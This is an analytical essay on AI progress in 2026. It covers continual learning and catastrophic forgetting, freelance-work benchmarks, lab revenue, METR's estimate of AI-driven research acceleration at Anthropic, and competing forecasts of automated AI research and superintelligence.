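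The coding company Cursor has gone further towards changing the model itself. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described its method in a podcast summarized by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). Every five hours, Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on internal benchmarks, then deploys it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't. This lets a model learn from use, but a single model shared by all customers won't learn the habits of one office.

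Other work remained at the research stage. S&P Global (2026) described an Nvidia technique that updates a model's weights as it processes input, by training it to predict the next token of that input. Google's experimental HOPE model, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, to protect older knowledge. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

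If memory features count, Patel's prediction came true, but he doesn't seem to have thought that they solved the problem. In August he was still writing about continual learning as something to come, and in late November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that models' lack of basic learning abilities still made them less productive.

### Why updating the weights is hard

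The obvious alternative to notes is to train the model a little after each day's work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task severely damages what it learned before. Researchers noticed this early in the history of neural networks, according to Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* It happens because a network stores many skills in the same weights.

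A toy model with two weights shows the mechanism. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

1. The model learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.
2. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3.
3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would satisfy both examples. Training doesn't find them because it reduces only the error on the new example and does nothing to preserve the old answer. Mixing old examples into the new training would help, and labs do this. Another common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the main weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer reports that it works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

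In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed the problem with O'Neill, Beren Millidge and John Schulman. Millidge, whose essay on expert data had influenced Patel in 2025, is chief technology officer of Zyphra. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. O'Neill said that when developers make hundreds of small updates for one firm or task, the model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. This happens both when the model imitates examples and when it learns from another model's feedback on its own output. RL does less damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

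Millidge's explanation of why RL works so well may also help explain that limit. Imitation trains the model to match every token of an example, including many that don't matter. RL trains it only on whether its answer was right, which filters out the noise but provides very little information. If a firm extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, a training document can state the new rule, but RL can reward the right answer only after the model happens to try it. So RL on workplace feedback, which Greenblatt suggests companies could use, might improve a model's judgment but would be a slow way to teach it the facts of a particular job.

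Millidge described a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. He said a base model eventually stops improving if developers keep training it, which is why they start over with a new one. The three expected the interval between new models to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point they thought continual learning would really be solved. Such frequent new models would deal with stale knowledge, but Patel's video editor would also need a model trained on what happened in his own office.

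In February, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argued in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that lasting knowledge has to move into a model's weights. They called current models "amnesiacs" that start again from a summary once their context is full. The memory a model needs for its context grows in proportion to the context's length and soon exceeds the memory needed for all its weights. Amodei regarded this memory requirement as an engineering problem.

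Rich Sutton wants a more radical change. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual, and he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. This objection applies to any RL environment, since even a faithful copy of an office omits most of the real one's detail.

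Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units so a network can keep learning. But Oak Lab has yet to build the trillion-parameter learner it aims for, which would run on 20 watts. The difficulties O'Neill described are evidence that current methods fall short, but they don't show that Sutton's alternative would work at that scale.

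The September participants accepted much of Patel's account of how models learn but expected useful remote workers much sooner than he had in 2025. O'Neill guessed that an AI that could work remotely on complex projects for a month was one year away if it had good programmatic access to its tools, and two if it had to use a browser. Schulman expected a usable but uneven version in about a year. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many odd tasks.

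### Better at freelance work

AI improved most in 2026 at doing paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

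This score, too, measures skill on arrival. It rose because the labs built new models, not because agents learned from months of work for the same client. An agent could score 41.3% and still do no better on a client's twentieth project than on the first.

Freelance work also suits current models better than many jobs do, because a client hiring a stranger has to put much of the necessary context into the brief, while an employer can leave a new employee to absorb it. Even so, the increase fits poorly with Patel's 2025 forecast. In December Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. A sixteenfold rise in about a year on projects that clients had paid for means that models became more useful, and they did so without human-like learning.

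### Is slow adoption an excuse?

People with short timelines often say that AI has had a limited economic effect because new technology takes time to spread. Patel called this explanation "cope". Borrowing a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly. He thought AI workers should find it easier still, because they could read a company's Slack messages and files within minutes and share what other copies had learned. An employer takes a risk with each new person, but could hire as many copies as it liked of a model it had already vetted. Since firms hire people all the time despite the trouble, Patel concluded that the models must lack the necessary abilities.

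Amodei told Patel that adoption has delays of its own. Claude Code is easy to install, yet individual developers and startups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and senior managers have to justify the expense and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. This is good evidence of such delays, because the product is equally capable in both cases. Mowshowitz also thought Patel was plainly wrong, and asked what Patel would expect if all work on new models stopped immediately. If people kept finding new uses for the existing models for years, a lack of ability could not have been the only thing limiting their use.

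But these delays leave much unexplained. Anthropic's own staff face few of them, yet in February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made work only about 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. (Mowshowitz thought this was too low and put his own speed-up above 500%.) Amodei also said he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI already. He and Patel therefore disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Both thought models still lacked important abilities, and Amodei added that there would be a delay even after models had them.

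Patel's strongest evidence was revenue. In December 2025 he wrote that the labs earned "4 orders of magnitude" less than AGI would, given that knowledge workers are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year. In the interview he put human wages at $50 trillion. Anthropic was then earning about $10 billion a year, or 1/5,000 of that, a gap that rounds to four orders of magnitude.

It has since narrowed considerably. According to a securities filing reported by Fortune in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company took in $17 billion that quarter. At that rate it would earn $68 billion a year:

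$50 trillion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 735

That is a little under three orders of magnitude, and adding the other labs' revenue would narrow the gap further. Wages are also too high a target for AI revenue. If AI did all that work for a tenth of what people charge, it would bring in $5 trillion, only about 74 times Anthropic's current revenue rate. So the revenue gap is a poor measure of how much ability models lack.

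The growth in revenue can't settle the argument about adoption either, because the models improved while more firms were adopting them. A delay of a year or so could explain part of the gap. If revenue grows tenfold a year, as Amodei said Anthropic's had, a one-year delay reduces revenue by a factor of ten. That leaves a factor of about 70 unexplained on Patel's measure, or about 7 if AI sells its work at a tenth of human wages.

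Quarterly revenue growth had slowed to about 47% by the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would bring Anthropic's revenue alone to about $100 billion a year, so Patel's December 2025 forecast of hundreds of billions for the whole industry by 2030 looks cautious.

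## Why did Patel come to expect superintelligence by 2030?

In December 2025 Patel considered a reply that would have reconciled his critics' short timelines with their enthusiasm for RL. On this view, RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, not teach a model every job. A million copies of that researcher could then work out how to make machines learn efficiently from experience.

Patel rejected the idea for two reasons. People had been looking for the algorithm behind AGI for most of a century, and he thought it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover it. He compared the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. His second reason was the PowerPoint case, since such a lab wouldn't need to train a consultant's skills into its models.

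Less than a year later, Patel (2026) accepted a version of the reply in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. He attributed the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where people can check the answers. One of those debates, Patel's September interview *Noam Brown* (2026), had already covered what the surge in mathematics implied for automated AI research.

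### The argument of November 2026

Spelled out as premises, the new argument runs:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable solutions.
2. In mathematics, this was enough to solve problems that had defeated leading experts for decades, even though AI still lacks other abilities that mathematicians have.
3. AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because labs care whether a method works and have little need for new theory.
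4. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
5. Automated researchers will then fit many years of progress into about one, and the resulting systems will have the abilities that current models lack.

Models' rapid progress in mathematics supports the second premise. Patel recalls that in 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school contest. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though people could still say that nobody had tried hard to solve those ones. Then OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

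Patel grants that the progress is uneven. AI has done best at finding proofs and counterexamples, and he quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so he argues that a system can come to dominate a field quickly even with large gaps in what it can do.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Working through thousands of small conjectures would be worth much more in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures is useful to them mainly if it leads to new theory. An AI lab wants cheaper training or a smarter model, and will happily use a method that nobody can explain. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. His friend Sholto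 Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could speed up training and carry information across long sequences. A persistent system that had read everything might have combined these findings sooner.

That seems a fair description of much of deep learning. But a computer can verify a formal proof in mathematics with little computing power, while a lab may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design still helps at scale. Automated researchers could therefore have far more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

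### Is AI research already speeding up?

Patel's main evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees on the project. METR held about 15 interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and took no payment.

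Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

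The estimate depends heavily on the method and the models included. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

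Part of the case rests on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged rate of progress apart from one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. The reported speed-up was also higher than some informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

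Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) judges that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would give superintelligence within a year.

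Patel's other two pieces of evidence are weaker because they measure how much the labs use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. Among the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most, daily use rose from about $1,000 each at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The median researcher's daily use rose from $162 in July to over $600 in mid-August, according to *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) ("$7,000 a day: OpenAI researchers go wild for AI coding") from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. These figures are based on public prices, so OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a similar trend to the data.

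Spending on agents can grow much faster than what they achieve. The same news report describes companies that ranked employees by AI use and then found that the extra productivity might not justify the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

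Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy.

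So Claude was grading its own contribution, and its share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster projects finish. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the remaining work could increase that speed-up, and waiting for experiments could reduce it.

### How much acceleration does 2030 need?

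Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so progress would be roughly six times as fast as before. The table compares that speedup with METR's estimates.

| Pace compared with before | Time to repeat six years of progress | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 5.5 years | METR's lowest estimate |
| 1.4× | 4.3 years | METR, with other labs' models included |
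| 1.9× | 3.2 years | METR's main estimate |
| 2.9× | 2.1 years | METR's highest estimate |
| 6× | 1 year | Patel's expectation after automation |

On METR's main estimate, a second advance of that size would arrive around the start of 2030 even if research never sped up again. Patel's date therefore depends less on an intelligence explosion than his account suggests, provided that one more such advance is enough for superintelligence. That is a large assumption, because the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. The estimate also depends on computing power continuing to grow as it did after 2020, when much larger training runs produced a good part of the gains.

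### What Patel kept

On 24 November Patel answered readers' objections in a video. One reader, Jim, wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that anyone who looks at GPT-6 and expects it to automate all office work is "totally wrong". He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", the test he had put to Amodei in February.

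Patel still thinks that models learn poorly. He no longer concludes from this that superintelligence is far off, because he now thinks a system that learns poorly can still do the research that leads to one that learns well. Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo had made much the same point in reply to his June 2025 essay.

This answers his first objection of December 2025, but only by analogy. A system that couldn't learn an editor's job solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had struggled with for generations. So an AI that can't learn as a child does may still make a discovery that has long eluded people. But mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely before any AI worked on it, and nobody has done the same for the problem of learning like a person.

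None of the five premises deals with the second objection, about the consultant's skills. That objection was weak from the start, because labs also want revenue. A lab's statements about its research goals are better evidence of what it is trying to do than its purchases of slide-making exercises. In autumn 2025, before Patel's December essay, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI says it reached that goal by September 2026, with a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

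### Who defines success?

Cindy Wu, writing on X, objected to the claim that AI research is easy to check. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one that a model can raise only by getting better at the ability it is meant to measure. That takes data and environments, and Wu called this "most of the game of making AGI". She thought Patel had avoided the hard part by assuming that AI would automate the data as well.

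Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pre-training, researchers use held-out loss, the model's error when it predicts text kept out of its training data. For general intelligence, he suggested measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or how soon an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

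Held-out loss is a good measure of pre-training, and it is hard to cheat on if the text is new. But lower loss hasn't given models the ability to learn a job, which was Patel's original complaint. The video-game test comes closer to measuring that ability, since people pick up new games quickly and current models don't. A lab would need a steady supply of unfamiliar games, or its models would get good at games without getting better at learning new ones. The relativity test would be hard to run with today's methods, because models need trillions of tokens and far less text than that survives from before 1700.

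His second point was that learning algorithms are general. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked well for predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs and are now useful in many subjects. A breakthrough on a narrow measure can therefore help with many other tasks.

However, the history of reasoning models supports Wu as much as Patel. The RL algorithm behind o1 was general enough to carry over to office work, but to train models for that work, labs still paid for material specific to it, namely copies of Excel and Slack with tasks and graders.

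On data, Patel cited his site's pre-training study, which he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. The computing probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. The study found that data mattered more than model design. Although this seems at first to support Wu, Patel argues that an automated researcher could improve data too. The main improvements in public datasets were better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else.

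This answers Wu's objection well for pre-training, but the objection is strongest for RL, where labs have paid doctors and other specialists to define good answers. An automated researcher might learn to build RL environments without these specialists, but the success of text filtering is little evidence that it will.

### The remaining disagreement

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, who disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's figure as around 20%, and Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years.

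Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to produce still better AI. This loop continues through many orders of magnitude and might deliver ten years of progress in six months.

Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI, but whether that loop keeps going depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. Five doublings take just under two years if each takes half as long as the one before, but more than eight years if each takes 25% longer. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment. One year of faster progress isn't enough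 to tell whether the loop will keep going or soon fizzle out, and Erdil reasonably considers the evidence too thin for high confidence.

Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, unless someone substantially slows the companies down. He accepts that current models use data inefficiently, but he expects this and similar limits to "melt away" once research accelerates, and AI to then learn quickly from all sorts of experience. In December 2025, Patel had expected that ability to take another 5 to 10 years.

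| Forecaster | Forecast in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Patel | superintelligence by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | above 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| Erdil | around 20% for the same, with a median of 2040 for full automation |
| Mowshowitz | somewhat under 50% for an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 |
| Lambert | much of pre-training research automated in two to three years, without general superintelligence |

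Mowshowitz's figure comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Erdil is less sceptical than his 2040 median suggests. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest store for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. In December 2025, Patel listed laundry among the tasks robots couldn't do without a human-like learner. Success at either task wouldn't show how much practice the system had needed.

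The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of Patel's argument but not its last step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pre-training research in two to three years, at least the choice of model designs and data for the current class of models. He believes top researchers see this acceleration in engineering and conclude that AI will soon be better than them at their whole job. He expects the acceleration to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

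Lambert's examples show why checkable goals may not be enough. Labs can easily measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or what an answer costs, and he expects agents to bring both close to the limits of the hardware. But if a lab's software already used 40% of what its chips could do, perfect software would be only 2.5 times as efficient. Improving efficiency by further orders of magnitude would require designing chips and models together, which takes longer. Cheaper models would spread through the economy quickly, but Lambert doubts they would be superhuman at economically valuable work outside mathematics and coding.

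He is scathing about the quality of RL environments, and many researchers told him that much of what they buy is "frankly crap". Yet the leading labs see a clear return on them, and he thinks the faults can be fixed. That counts somewhat against Wu, because ordinary engineering may be enough to produce better environments. It also means that labs could keep improving their models for some time by training them in better environments, without discovering how to make them learn the way Patel's video editors do.
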